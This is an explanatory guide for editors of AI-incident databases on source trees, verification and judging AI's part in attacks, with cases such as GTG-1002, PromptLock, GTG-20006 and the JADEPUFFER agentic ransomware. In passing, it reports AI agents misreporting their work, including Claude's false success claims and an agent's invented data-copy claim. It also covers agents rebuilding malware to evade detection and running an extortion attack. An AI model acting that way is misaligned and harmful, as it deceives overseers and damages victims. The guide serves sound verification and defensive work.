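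A campaign can reasonably be counted in more than one way. GTG-1002 could be one incident (the campaign), a handful (the successful break-ins) or about 30 (the targets). The AI Incident Database counts it as one, which works well if the record also has separate fields for targets and victims, so that researchers can count whichever is relevant. Comparisons between databases are misleading when one counts campaigns and another counts victims.

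### Following a claim to its source

To find out how many sources support a claim, an editor can draw a *source tree*. It begins with whoever observed the thing in question and branches out to everyone who repeated it:

1. Choose one claim, because different claims in the same article may have different sources.
2. Follow each attribution back ("police said", "according to the company") until it reaches someone who saw the event, held the records or examined the evidence.
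3. For each document along the way, write down whether it adds an observation, an expert's opinion or nothing.
4. Count the observers, not the documents.

Reports often don't name their sources, but shared mistakes can show that they have a common origin. An article on GTG-1002 that gives the original request rate, which Anthropic corrected after a day, almost certainly took it, directly or indirectly, from the first version of the company's post. Identical quotations and distinctive round numbers are weaker evidence of a shared source.

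Even researchers who work with these databases can miss when one report relies on another. Russo and colleagues illustrate their paper with two articles about an Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent, and describe them as independent accounts. The second article attributes its version to "local news reports", and the first appears to be one. The articles are useful for testing whether software can match reports, but they may contain only one account of what happened.

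Databases can depend on a few sources in the same way. In one part of the Agent Incident Registry, 75 of 336 records had the same security blog as their first source. None of the 75 involved actual harm, so removing them raised the share of records with harm from 24% to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Even if every record is accurate, the percentage depends heavily on what a few publishers chose to write about.

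Repeated data can also look like new evidence when a well-known organisation republishes it. Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes an annual report on data breaches that draws on many organisations' records. The 2026 edition includes data on 832 accounts that one AI company had banned. Verizon's analysis of those accounts may be new, but the AI company decided which accounts to ban and what to share about them. A policy paper that cites both the company and Verizon for the same finding is citing one set of observations twice.

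The next step can be *circular sourcing*, in which a claim returns to its originator as apparent confirmation. This would happen if the AI company cited Verizon's report as outside support for its own figures. It can happen without dishonesty, since each party may assume that the other checked. An editor can catch this by asking what the second party would still know if the first had never published or shared anything.

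### The source tree for GTG-1002

The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports for the GTG-1002 campaign. The main branches of the tree look like this:

- **Anthropic's account records and investigation**
  - Anthropic's full report and shorter post, 13 November 2025
    - AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025), which credits the company in its headline
    - Ars Technica's article, which adds outside experts' opinions
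    - MITRE's catalogue entry, which calls the event the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign"
  - Jacob Klein's interview with CyberScoop, which adds some reasons for blaming China and details of what people did
  - Logan Graham's testimony to Congress, which adds an estimate of the labour saved

Only the last two branches add facts about the campaign, and both come from Anthropic employees. Anthropic is therefore this tree's only source for the claim that the break-ins happened. The rest of the 34 need to be sorted the same way, and an article that quotes a named victim or another company's logs would be stronger evidence than all the retellings combined.

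The experts in Ars Technica's article objected that security professionals and developers who use AI for legitimate work report only modest gains. This objection draws on experience from outside Anthropic, so it is independent evidence about how plausible the claims are. Because the experts did not observe the attack, an editor should record their objection separately from the evidence that the attack took place.

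The database's notes make it fairly clear that its entry relies on Anthropic's report. In the copy of the entry in Longterm Wiki's *Claude Code Espionage*, the editors link to that report and explain that the incident's date, 13 November, is the day Anthropic published its findings. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September, and MITRE dates the campaign to September. Software that compared the two catalogues by date could therefore treat the two entries as different attacks. Separate fields for the event date and the publication date would prevent this.

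### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. As it ran, PromptLock generated its attack scripts using an OpenAI model that anyone can download. ESET had found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

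ESET's announcement described PromptLock as a probable proof of concept or unfinished work that nobody had seen in a real attack, and noted that a function for destroying data did not appear to work yet. ESET also published digital fingerprints of seven files, so other researchers could find and study the same code. This is better evidence than Anthropic offered for GTG-1002, but it shows only that the code existed, not who wrote it or why.

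*AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a statement from New York University's engineering school, identified PromptLock as a prototype built by the doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues to show that language models could carry out a whole ransomware attack. According to the statement, ESET learned two days after its announcement that PromptLock was "not actual malware". This account makes ESET look more mistaken than it was, since ESET had already suggested that PromptLock was a proof of concept. The university also had an interest, because the story brought attention to its research.

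On 3 September ESET updated its announcement to say that the study's authors had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples, which is more cautious than the university's version. ESET took this as support for its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but still claimed to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

That claim can be defended if "ransomware" means any program with the necessary functions. But many readers will take it to mean that criminals had begun using AI to hold files hostage, and PromptLock isn't evidence of that. The reports trace back to two original sources, ESET for the files and the NYU team for their purpose, and both say that PromptLock was a proof of concept. The misunderstanding arose because reports repeated the word "first" but left out the sentence about the proof of concept.

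The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* shows how this affects a database. The entry lists five articles from 4 to 6 September and correctly labels the event a hazard, because no harm had occurred. But the software classified each article separately, and the hazard label won by only three votes to two. The two articles it labelled as incidents were a general article on ransomware and a story from the South African broadcaster eNCA, "First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered", dated three days after ESET's update. Its explanation was that PromptLock harms people by locking their data, as if it had been used on someone. Two more articles labelled this way would have changed the whole entry's label to incident.

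The entry also contains nothing from August. If the monitor picked up the first wave of coverage, the four-day window would probably have put it in a separate entry, where the NYU correction might never appear. An editor who learns of a correction should search for every record based on the original claim, starting with the name ESET chose and the date it published. A database of AI misuse should not count PromptLock as an incident unless someone finds that a criminal used the code.

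## Verifying that the event happened

A source tree identifies the people who say they observed an event, but they may be mistaken or lying. To find out, an editor needs evidence that they don't control. These are the main checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Check | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the reporter what each claim rests on | A record or a witness stands behind the claim | Whether the record is genuine and complete |
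| Search for indicators of compromise | Someone else's network came into contact with the file or server | Who was behind it and what they took |
| Ask the victim | The event happened and did certain damage | Usually who did it |
| Ask another company with its own view of the event | Two organisations recorded the same activity | Anything that only one of them could see |
| Ask the authorities | An agency accepts the claim | Whether it had evidence of its own |
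| Ask the accused | The accused accepts some of the facts | The facts still in dispute |
| Have a trusted outsider inspect the evidence in confidence | The reporter's records match its public claims | Events that the records don't cover |

Few entries need all of these checks, and an editor can stop when another check wouldn't change the entry. The father's bank statement and phone records may be enough to establish that he took a call and sent money. A claim that Russian spies stole military technology needs more evidence. Most of these checks can't establish whether the attackers used AI, so that needs separate evidence.

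### The GTG-20006 case

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that hackers it calls GTG-20006 used Claude in attacks on governments, military bodies, diplomats and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then redirected guests' traffic to their own servers and tried to infect the guests' devices. Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments have tied to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

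Anthropic published indicators of compromise for this case but not for GTG-1002. It also pointed readers to Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), a report on the hotel attacks, so outsiders have much more evidence to check.

### Asking what each claim rests on

The wording of a report often suggests what to ask. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations "targeted in the actor's operational planning, reconnaissance, and live operations". Because this count covers planning, it may include organisations that were never attacked. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reported this as a campaign that "hit more than 20 government and defense organizations".

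An editor should therefore ask how many of the organisations the hackers got into. The report gives only a partial count. It describes stolen mail records from at least eight organisations and copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, but these groups may overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

How Anthropic measured the thefts also matters. The hackers reportedly took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic's investigators may have seen the records themselves, or they may have seen Claude or one of the hackers state the number. The difference is important because Claude made false claims of success in the GTG-1002 case.

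A good answer gives the editor something specific to check. A refusal shows little by itself, because some reasons for secrecy are sound.

### Searching for indicators

A published indicator becomes evidence of an attack only when someone finds it on a network that the reporter doesn't control. How much a match proves depends on the type of indicator. The digital fingerprint of a file is practically unique, so a ministry that finds a match on one of its computers had that exact file. A server address is weaker evidence, because hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another. If hackers used an address in July, a connection to it in March may have been a visit to an earlier customer's online shop. Microsoft gives the date it first saw each of its indicators, which helps rule out such matches.

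Failing to find a match is weak evidence that nothing happened, since many organisations soon delete their logs. It is especially weak for GTG-20006. According to Anthropic, the hackers' AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until none of them did. Rebuilding a program normally changes its fingerprint, so each victim could have a different file, none of them on a published list.

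### Two other reports on the hotel attacks

The best independent evidence for the hotel attacks is *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026), which describes compromised Wi-Fi equipment in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues work for the security company ReliaQuest and drew on its investigations. Their report came out on 23 July, before Anthropic's, and mentions neither Anthropic nor any use of AI by the hackers, so it almost certainly doesn't derive from Anthropic's records. It also advertises ReliaQuest's software, but that gives the company no reason to support Anthropic's story.

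Microsoft published its report eight days later. It runs the sign-in service that the hackers were abusing, and its security software is on many Windows computers, so it was well placed to see the attacks itself. Its list of 12 indicators includes all four web domains and all three server addresses that Capraro and colleagues had listed. Microsoft clearly had evidence of its own, because it dates six of these seven indicators to before ReliaQuest's report and lists five that ReliaQuest didn't have. It cites that report, though, and could have copied some of the shared indicators. It first saw the seventh, a domain, on 23 July, the day the report appeared.

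Whether that evidence was independent of Anthropic is harder to judge. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support during this investigation" but doesn't explain what they contributed. An editor therefore has to consider each claim separately:

| Claim in Anthropic's report | Capraro and colleagues | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers redirected hotel guests' traffic | Observed it | Observed it |
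| They tried to infect guests' devices | Did not report it | Observed it on Windows, with signs of it on Android |
| They abused a genuine Microsoft sign-in process to enter accounts | Observed attempts in a few cases | Observed attempts |
| They belonged to Midnight Blizzard | Saw similarities to a different Russian group | Agrees and gives reasons |
| They used AI | Did not mention it | Agrees, without naming the AI system |
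| They stole from drone makers and a North African authority | Did not mention it | Did not mention it |

The hotel attacks are well established. Anthropic is still the only source for the claims that drone technology and identity records were stolen, which are among the most serious in the case.

It is less certain who carried out the attacks than that they happened. Capraro and colleagues thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a group that works for Russian military intelligence. They didn't attribute the attacks to APT28, partly because the servers didn't match those in its earlier campaigns and the hackers seemed less careful. Microsoft also noticed similarities to APT28 but attributed the attacks to Midnight Blizzard, citing similar victims and technical overlaps with that group's earlier operations. Microsoft's attribution is more persuasive because the company had more data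 and explained its reasoning.

Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft is weaker corroboration than it seems, because an attribution "consistent with public reporting" may be based partly on that reporting. Anthropic has some evidence of its own. One of the operators spoke Russian, and the targets would interest the Russian state. But both facts would fit either of the two Russian agencies.

Microsoft's statement about AI may likewise draw on Anthropic's or OpenAI's records. Until Microsoft explains what the statement is based on, an editor shouldn't count it as a second observation.

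It is also unclear whether all three companies were watching the same hackers. Anthropic's list of the hackers' malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft describes a program that disguises itself as a "Cloud Sync Service". This is a promising link, but Anthropic published after Microsoft and could have borrowed the name. The evidence would be better if a hotel later found addresses from the July reports in its logs next to a server address that only Anthropic had listed.

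Microsoft edited its page on 5 October, nearly four weeks after Anthropic's report came out. An editor who wants to know what Microsoft had established separately should look for a copy saved before 10 September.

### Confirmation from victims and authorities

A victim can confirm damage that nobody else can see. Anthropic didn't name the victims of GTG-20006, but it described some of them in detail. One was a North African authority that held registry data on more than half a million companies. A journalist could probably identify a few candidates and ask them, but an incident database shouldn't publish guesses about who the victims were.

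The most useful question to ask a victim is how it learned of the break-in. If the victim learned of it from Anthropic and then found nothing in its own logs, its confirmation adds no new observation. A denial is also hard to interpret, because the victim may want to avoid embarrassment or may not know about the break-in. According to Anthropic, for example, the hackers configured the WhatsApp accounts they hijacked so that the owners wouldn't notice.

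Anthropic shared intelligence from its cases with authorities "where appropriate". That gave the authorities a chance to check the claims, but it doesn't show that they did. The American and British view that Midnight Blizzard works for Russian intelligence doesn't confirm this campaign either, because it concerns the group in general. If an agency does endorse Anthropic's account, the editor needs to find out whether the agency had separate evidence, as with the advisory on distillation.

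### Hearing the accused

A denial from Russia would be very weak evidence, because Russia would deny a true accusation as readily as a false one. A reply is useful if it contains facts that others can check, such as the release dates a Moonshot employee cited in response to the claim about Kimi K3. A reply can also prevent harm to someone innocent.

The dispute between MeetingTV and Koi Security shows how much harm a false accusation might do, although it concerns an alleged error by a security company rather than AI misuse. On 30 December 2025, Koi published a report on a hacking operation that it linked to China. The report's list of indicators included a web domain belonging to MeetingTV, an American videoconferencing start-up. MeetingTV sued in March 2026. It alleges that Koi's AI platform, Wings, invented the domain's connection to the operation and that Koi published it without enough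 human checking. Security products around the world then blocked MeetingTV's services, according to the summary of the complaint in CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error* (2026). MeetingTV says this effectively destroyed its business.

Koi corrected the report on 12 February, 44 days after publication. It removed the domain and said it had found "no evidence" of a connection to the hackers. But in April it asked the court to dismiss MeetingTV's lawsuit, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026). Koi argues that security research is protected speech and that its report never accused MeetingTV of being the hacker. It also suggests that security companies may have blocked MeetingTV for other reasons, including online complaints and a report by another firm, Proofpoint. MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael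 Robertson, told Axios that the dispute with Proofpoint was resolved quickly. Palo Alto Networks, which bought Koi in April and is now also a defendant, calls the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging".

Koi's correction is strong evidence that the domain didn't belong on the list, but it doesn't establish why the mistake happened. MeetingTV points out that a browser extension Koi cited as a link between two hacking campaigns can't be identified among the extensions listed in Koi's report, and argues that this could be an AI error or some other basic flaw. Axios found no direct evidence in the court filings that AI produced the finding, and Palo Alto Networks declined to answer questions about Koi's use of AI.

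Both sides have an interest in the dispute. MeetingTV is suing for damages. It also alleges that Koi published its report while negotiating the company's sale in order to show off its AI platform, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*. If MeetingTV is right about the timing, Koi had a reason to want an impressive report, but that doesn't establish what went wrong.

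Robertson says that Koi didn't contact him before publication. According to Techzine, he found out about the report only after asking several security firms about the blocks. If Koi had emailed him, it might have discovered the error before anyone blocked the domain. Such a warning could give real hackers time to move their servers or destroy evidence, but a researcher can ask the owner of one doubtful domain about it without revealing the rest of the investigation.

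The case also complicates the argument that a hospital can safely block a server address without believing the rest of a report. The owner of a harmless domain loses customers if thousands of organisations block it, and may struggle to undo the damage. In early June, almost four months after Koi's correction, only some security companies had begun to lower their risk ratings for MeetingTV's domain.

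Such blocks can look like corroboration. Anyone who looked up the domain after Koi's report might have found many security companies calling it malicious, so an editor should ask which of them had examined the domain themselves.

The AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1587* (2026), attributes the accusation to MeetingTV and mentions Koi's correction. But its title calls Koi's report "AI-Assisted" without a hedge, and its description leaves out Koi's defence. A sentence on that defence would have made the entry fairer.

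### Reasons for withholding evidence

Companies commonly give three reasons for keeping evidence secret: protecting victims' privacy, protecting a continuing investigation, and not teaching other attackers. Each is a good reason to withhold some things but not others.

Victims may stop cooperating with a company that exposes them, and publishing stolen data would harm them again. These risks justify leaving out victims' names and files, but rarely the address of a server that the hackers rented, which usually identifies no victim.

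A continuing investigation is a reason to delay publication, because hackers who know they are being watched may switch servers. But it doesn't always justify waiting. Microsoft published its indicators while the hotel attacks were still going on and it was still working out how the hackers had got into the networks. A company that needs to wait can name a date when it will reconsider. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence it is holding back, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered the files.

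The risk of teaching attackers is most serious for prompts that get past a model's safeguards and for details of biological research. Publishing indicators doesn't teach anyone how to carry out an attack, but hackers can learn from them what defenders have noticed. This is a real drawback in the case of GTG-20006, because Microsoft found comments in the hackers' code that referred to its detection rules, and Anthropic describes a system for replacing malware as soon as a security product detects it. In such a case, giving some indicators privately to security companies may protect more people than publishing them.

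These are all reasons not to publish evidence, but they are much weaker reasons not to show it to a trustworthy outsider who has agreed to keep it confidential.

### Confidential inspection

MITRE, the non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, already runs a site where companies can confidentially report voice cloning, tampering with models and other malicious acts against AI systems, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A company that uses such a site can't easily argue that secrecy prevents it from telling anyone. But a confidential report still comes from an interested party, and sending it to MITRE doesn't verify it. The site is also a poor fit for GTG-20006, because it focuses on attacks against AI systems and GTG-20006's hackers used an AI system to attack other people.

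To verify the claims, someone would have to examine the records behind them. An inspection could work like this:

1. The company and the inspector agree in writing which claims to test.
2. The inspector chooses which records to examine.
3. The inspector contacts victims who consent and asks what they found in their own systems.
4. The inspector publishes which claims the evidence supported, what was off limits and who paid for the work.

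It matters a great deal who chooses the records. In an invented example, a company claims that hackers broke into 20 organisations, but it is wrong about four of them. If the inspector picks five of the 20 at random and investigates them thoroughly, the chance of missing all four errors is

$$\frac{\binom{16}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{4{,}368}{15{,}504} \approx 28\%.$$

With ten organisations, the chance falls to about 4%. If the company picks the organisations, it can offer the ones it is sure of, and the inspector learns nothing about the others.

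Even a careful inspector sees only the records that the company kept and handed over. Readers also have to trust the inspector, who may have interests too. An auditor paid by Anthropic may want to be hired again, and a Western intelligence agency may welcome a report that blames Russia. An inspector from a rival AI company would understand the records but might want to find fault with them.

Companies may also respond to demands for proof by publishing less. Martin reports that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, wrote after Anthropic's September report that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone gives them an incentive or requires it. His employer would be subject to any such requirement, but the concern is reasonable, since a company can avoid demands for proof by not publishing. Unless the law can compel companies to provide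 evidence, they need a reason to accept inspection. The most obvious one is that it would help them answer critics who dismiss their reports as impossible to verify.

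## Establishing what part AI played

ReliaQuest described the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi in detail without mentioning AI, although Anthropic and Microsoft both reported that the hackers used it. An editor can be sure that a break-in happened and still know very little about what AI contributed. There are four things to find out:

1. Did the attackers use AI at all?
2. Which steps did they use it for?
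3. How closely did people direct it?
4. How much uplift did it give them over what they could have done without it?

In the cloned-voice scam, suppose software produced the daughter's voice, and then a man posing as her lawyer came on the line and gave the father the bank details. The scammers used AI for one step, while a person picked the family, typed the words and collected the money. A good mimic might have fooled the father too. If so, the uplift from AI was small, even though the cloned voice convinced him.

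### How drug safety judges a single case

Drug-safety reviewers have a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. One common method is the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, in which a reviewer picks one of six categories:

| Category | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it fades when the patient stops the drug and, if anyone needs to test this, returns on restarting |
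| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the reaction fades on stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the reaction |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | The reviewer needs more data and expects to get it |
| Unassessable | The information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can fill the gaps |

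The other method is the Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. It scores the answers to ten questions. A case gets 2 points if the reaction came after the drug and loses 1 if it came before. It gets 2 points if there is no likely alternative cause and loses 1 if there is one. It also gets 1 point if the reaction improved when the patient stopped taking the drug, and 2 if it returned when the patient restarted. The remaining questions cover earlier reports, placebos, drug levels in the blood, dose, the patient's history and objective tests. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means probably, 1 to 4 means possibly, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful.

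In an invented case, a patient's liver damage begins after she starts a new painkiller (2 points), other reports have established the same reaction (1), blood tests confirm the damage (1), it improves when she stops taking the drug (1), and she has no other risk factor (2). The total is 7, or "probable". If she also drinks heavily, the last item scores −1 instead of 2, and the total falls to 4, or "possible".

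### Adapting the questions to AI misuse

Most of these questions have some counterpart in AI misuse:

| Drug-safety question | Question for AI misuse | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | Did the AI activity come before the step that the report credits to it? | Well, if somebody kept timestamps |
| Could something else have caused it? | Could a person or an ordinary script have done this step? | Well, though the answer is often unclear |
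| Was the drug in the patient's blood? | Do logs or malware contain prompts, model outputs or access keys? | Well |
| Did the reaction fade on stopping? | Did the attack stall when the AI company closed the account? | Partly |
| Did a higher dose make it worse? | Did more use of AI go with more damage? | Poorly, because a busy attacker does more of everything |
| Has the patient reacted this way before? | Has this attacker used AI before? | Only as a clue |
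| Did it return on restarting, or with a placebo? | None in a real attack | Not at all |

Cutting off access to the AI sometimes shows whether an attack depended on it. Some malware uses a hosted model to write its code during an attack, and Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There*, a security company's analysis, notes that such malware stops working as soon as the provider revokes its key. But if an attack continues after a ban, an editor can conclude little, because the attacker may have another account or another model. The covert research platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days.

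Researchers cannot ask criminals to repeat an attack with and without AI. Rerunning a captured attack in a laboratory shows what a model can do but doesn't establish what it did in the original attack. A placebo is impossible because attackers know whether they have AI.

The question of human direction has no counterpart in medicine, because nobody directs a drug after the patient takes it, so it needs separate evidence, such as the instructions people gave an AI agent. An editor should also leave out the Naranjo scale's point values, which were chosen for drugs.

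### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

A group that has used AI in one attack may not have used it in the next, so an attacker's history is only a clue to whether AI played a part in a particular attack. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues ignored this in their April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, which linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware events (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

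They got this figure by counting every recorded attack by eight groups that they considered users of AI. LockBit alone accounted for 815. By this method, if one member of LockBit had used a chatbot to polish one email, all 815 attacks would count. The executive summary then presented this claim about groups as a claim about attacks, stating that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

The evidence about the groups was also thin. The paper's list of groups cites general US government advisories for LockBit, RansomHub and ALPHV. For Akira, it cites a web article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025, which can't show what Akira did in 2024. The most relevant source is a report on FunkSec by the security company Check Point, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks (2.6%).

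The total of 2,811 has a problem too. The paper calls it the number of recorded ransomware events, but a later table lists ten "AI associated" groups, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly the same number. The two groups missing from the list of eight are Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199:

$$\frac{2{,}272}{2{,}272 + 340 + 199} = \frac{2{,}272}{2{,}811} = 80.83\%$$

The figure therefore appears to be the share of eight groups among ten, excluding every other ransomware gang. If all ten used AI, as the table's title implies, the same method would give 100%.

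Siegel and Zeijlemaker were affiliated with MIT Sloan, MIT's business school. The other two authors worked for Safe Security, which one of them had co-founded. The paper recommends using AI to estimate a company's cyber risk, and supports this with a Safe Security blog post about the company's own product, SAFE. The title page names the two authors' employer, but critics alleged that the paper failed to disclose advisory ties between MIT and Safe Security. Such ties would matter because readers may assume from MIT's name that someone independent had checked the vendor's claims.

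TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports two security researchers' reactions to the paper. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, called it "absolutely ridiculous". He said that it claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that this was untrue of the groups he monitored. He also objected that it treated Emotet, malware that he said had not existed for years, as AI-driven. The paper says slightly more cautiously that Emotet has "AI-like features", but it also calls WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs from 2017 that spread by fixed rules, "AI-powered". Marcus Hutchins said that he had laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology.

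MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and put up a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". The second point is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places. He promised an updated version. A copy on the MIT Sloan cybersecurity group's website has the April 2025 date and the same 80.83%, and its title page doesn't mark it as a revision.

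None of this shows that ransomware gangs weren't using AI in 2024, and it is even less useful for judging 2026, when the models are far more capable. To estimate what percentage of attacks involved AI in either year, researchers have to look for it in a sample of individual attacks.

### What different reporters can see

How an editor can look for AI in an attack depends on who is reporting it:

| Reporter | Can see | Has to infer |
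|---|---|---|
| AI company | Prompts, outputs and account records | Whether the attack worked, and what people did with other tools |
| Security vendor | Malware, commands and network traffic | Whether AI produced them, and what instructions people gave |
| Victim | The damage and its own logs | Most of the attackers' methods |
| Police who seize the attackers' computers | Saved chats, agent settings and messages between the attackers | Anything the attackers deleted |

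If attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, no AI company has records of what they did with it. A security vendor can then look only for traces of AI use in the code, such as long explanatory comments. But a human may have copied the code from a tutorial, or used an AI assistant to tidy up a program that already worked. Attackers can also delete the comments, so their absence doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

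A report by the Google Threat Intelligence Group in May 2026 is an example. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group used AI to develop an attack that bypassed an administration tool's two-factor login. The attack was a *zero-day*, meaning it exploited a flaw the software's maker didn't know about. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but the group's implementation errors probably hindered this, and the maker has since fixed the flaw.

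Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google did not believe the group had used Google's own model, Gemini, and did not identify the model the group did use. Google's evidence of AI use therefore can't have been a record of the group's requests to Gemini, and presumably came largely from the code. Google also had an interest in clearing Gemini. An editor should ask whether Google searched Gemini's logs for the exploit, because finding no match would be much better grounds for ruling out Gemini than anything in the style of the code.

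Expert Insights reports that AI helped the group both to discover the flaw and to write the attack. These claims need different evidence. The finished code may show that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw before asking the model to write the attack.

The OECD monitor's entry, *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026), describes both the attackers and the AI differently. It attributes the code to groups from North Korea, China and Russia, and its machine-written summary states that AI systems "autonomously developed and tested attack scripts". The software that wrote the summary may have merged this case with others in Google's report. Someone who counted the entry as a case of a government using autonomous AI would mistake criminals for government hackers and would have no good evidence that the AI acted autonomously.

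### JADEPUFFER

The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* entry calls a case from summer 2026 the "First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack", carried out "without human intervention". The claim came from the security company Sysdig and its director of threat research, Michael Clark. Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes an attacker who got in through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and moved to another server that held a company's production database. In this account, an AI agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

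Clark offers four lines of evidence that a language model was running the attack:

- **Comments in the code.** The agent's commands explained their own purpose, in phrases such as "High-ROI databases to drop". People rarely annotate commands that they will use once and throw away. This is good evidence that a model wrote the commands.
- **Speed.** After a login failed, the agent worked out why and sent 15 lines of corrected code 31 seconds later. That is too fast for a person to have written it, though not too fast for a person to have approved it. Approval at every step is less likely because there were more than 600 separate commands in a short period.
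- **Planted text.** The agent read some text that someone had planted on the target, and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This could be the best evidence of the four, but Clark doesn't reveal what the text was or what the agent did.
- **The Bitcoin address.** The ransom note gave an address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a live wallet with 737 transactions, and the operator may have supplied it.

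These lines of evidence come from one company's observation of the same operation, though Clark calls them independent. He admits that the Bitcoin question is unresolved. When he restated the case for autonomy three weeks later, he listed only the first three lines of evidence.

Sysdig probably had an unusually good view of the first server. Clark mentions planted text, a "jail" and captured files, which suggests the company set the server up as a decoy, although he doesn't call it one. Sysdig had a poorer view of the second server. The account of the damage there relies on captured commands, and Clark quotes nothing from the victim.

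Even by Sysdig's account, people did a lot. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a human had chosen the victim, set up the operation and provided the servers. The agent also had an administrator's password for the database, which Sysdig didn't see it steal. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained the password earlier, but Clark's report doesn't establish where it came from. "Without human intervention" is therefore wrong for the operation as a whole, though it may be right for the period between the break-in and the ransom note.

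*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes the main dissent, from Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel. He objected that second-hand reports overlooked the operator. Sysdig had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but people were using the name for the AI. Walton thought the operator was unskilled, because the agent hadn't saved the key needed to decrypt the files and the ransom note lacked a proper payment address. He did not dispute that an AI agent had carried out the attack.

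Other retellings added claims of their own:

- CyberScoop wrote that Sysdig had found evidence of several models in the attack, because the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. In Clark's report, these are among the things that the agent looked for on the victim's server. Looking for a key doesn't show that the attacker used the model.
- Trend Micro wrote that nobody had picked the target, which contradicts Clark. It relied on Sysdig's report and presented the case as confirmation of its own earlier forecasts.
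- The agent's comments claimed that it had copied the victim's data to another server before deleting it. Clark's report found no evidence of this, and Trend Micro considers the claim a likely invention by the model. Yet Clark told CyberScoop that a person had provided "the staging server used for the stolen data". Both can't be right, and an agent's description of its own work doesn't settle the matter.

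Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), a security company's article updated in October, notes that the whole account relies on one vendor and that no government agency has confirmed it.

Doubts from 2025 about whether a model could do this are no longer a good reason to reject the report, because AI agents now finish long programming tasks with little help, and the software flaws this agent exploited were old and well known. But that an agent could run this attack alone doesn't show that one did. Someone would need the agent's instructions and settings to establish how much freedom it had, and Clark says Sysdig could not see them.

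### Measuring uplift

Companies defending against these attacks may not need to know how much uplift AI gave the attacker. In *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026), Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24 advises them not to focus solely on whether an attacker is "AI-powered", because the stolen passwords and destroyed data are the same either way. The amount of uplift matters much more to a government deciding whether to restrict a model.

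Researchers can estimate uplift by giving the same task to two randomly chosen groups and letting only one of them use AI. If 24 of 40 people succeed with AI and 16 of 40 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 41. Even with 80 participants, the experiment would leave some doubt about whether AI helped at all. The result would also apply only to people of similar skill using that model, and a newer model might help much more.

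The choice of comparison can matter as much as the measurement. In another invented example, a hacker can break into two networks a month by hand, five with existing attack scripts, seven with a model that anyone can download, and eight with a company's hosted model. The hosted model's uplift is six networks a month compared with working by hand, three compared with the scripts, and one compared with the downloadable model. The harm the company could have prevented by refusing to help is closer to one network a month than to six.

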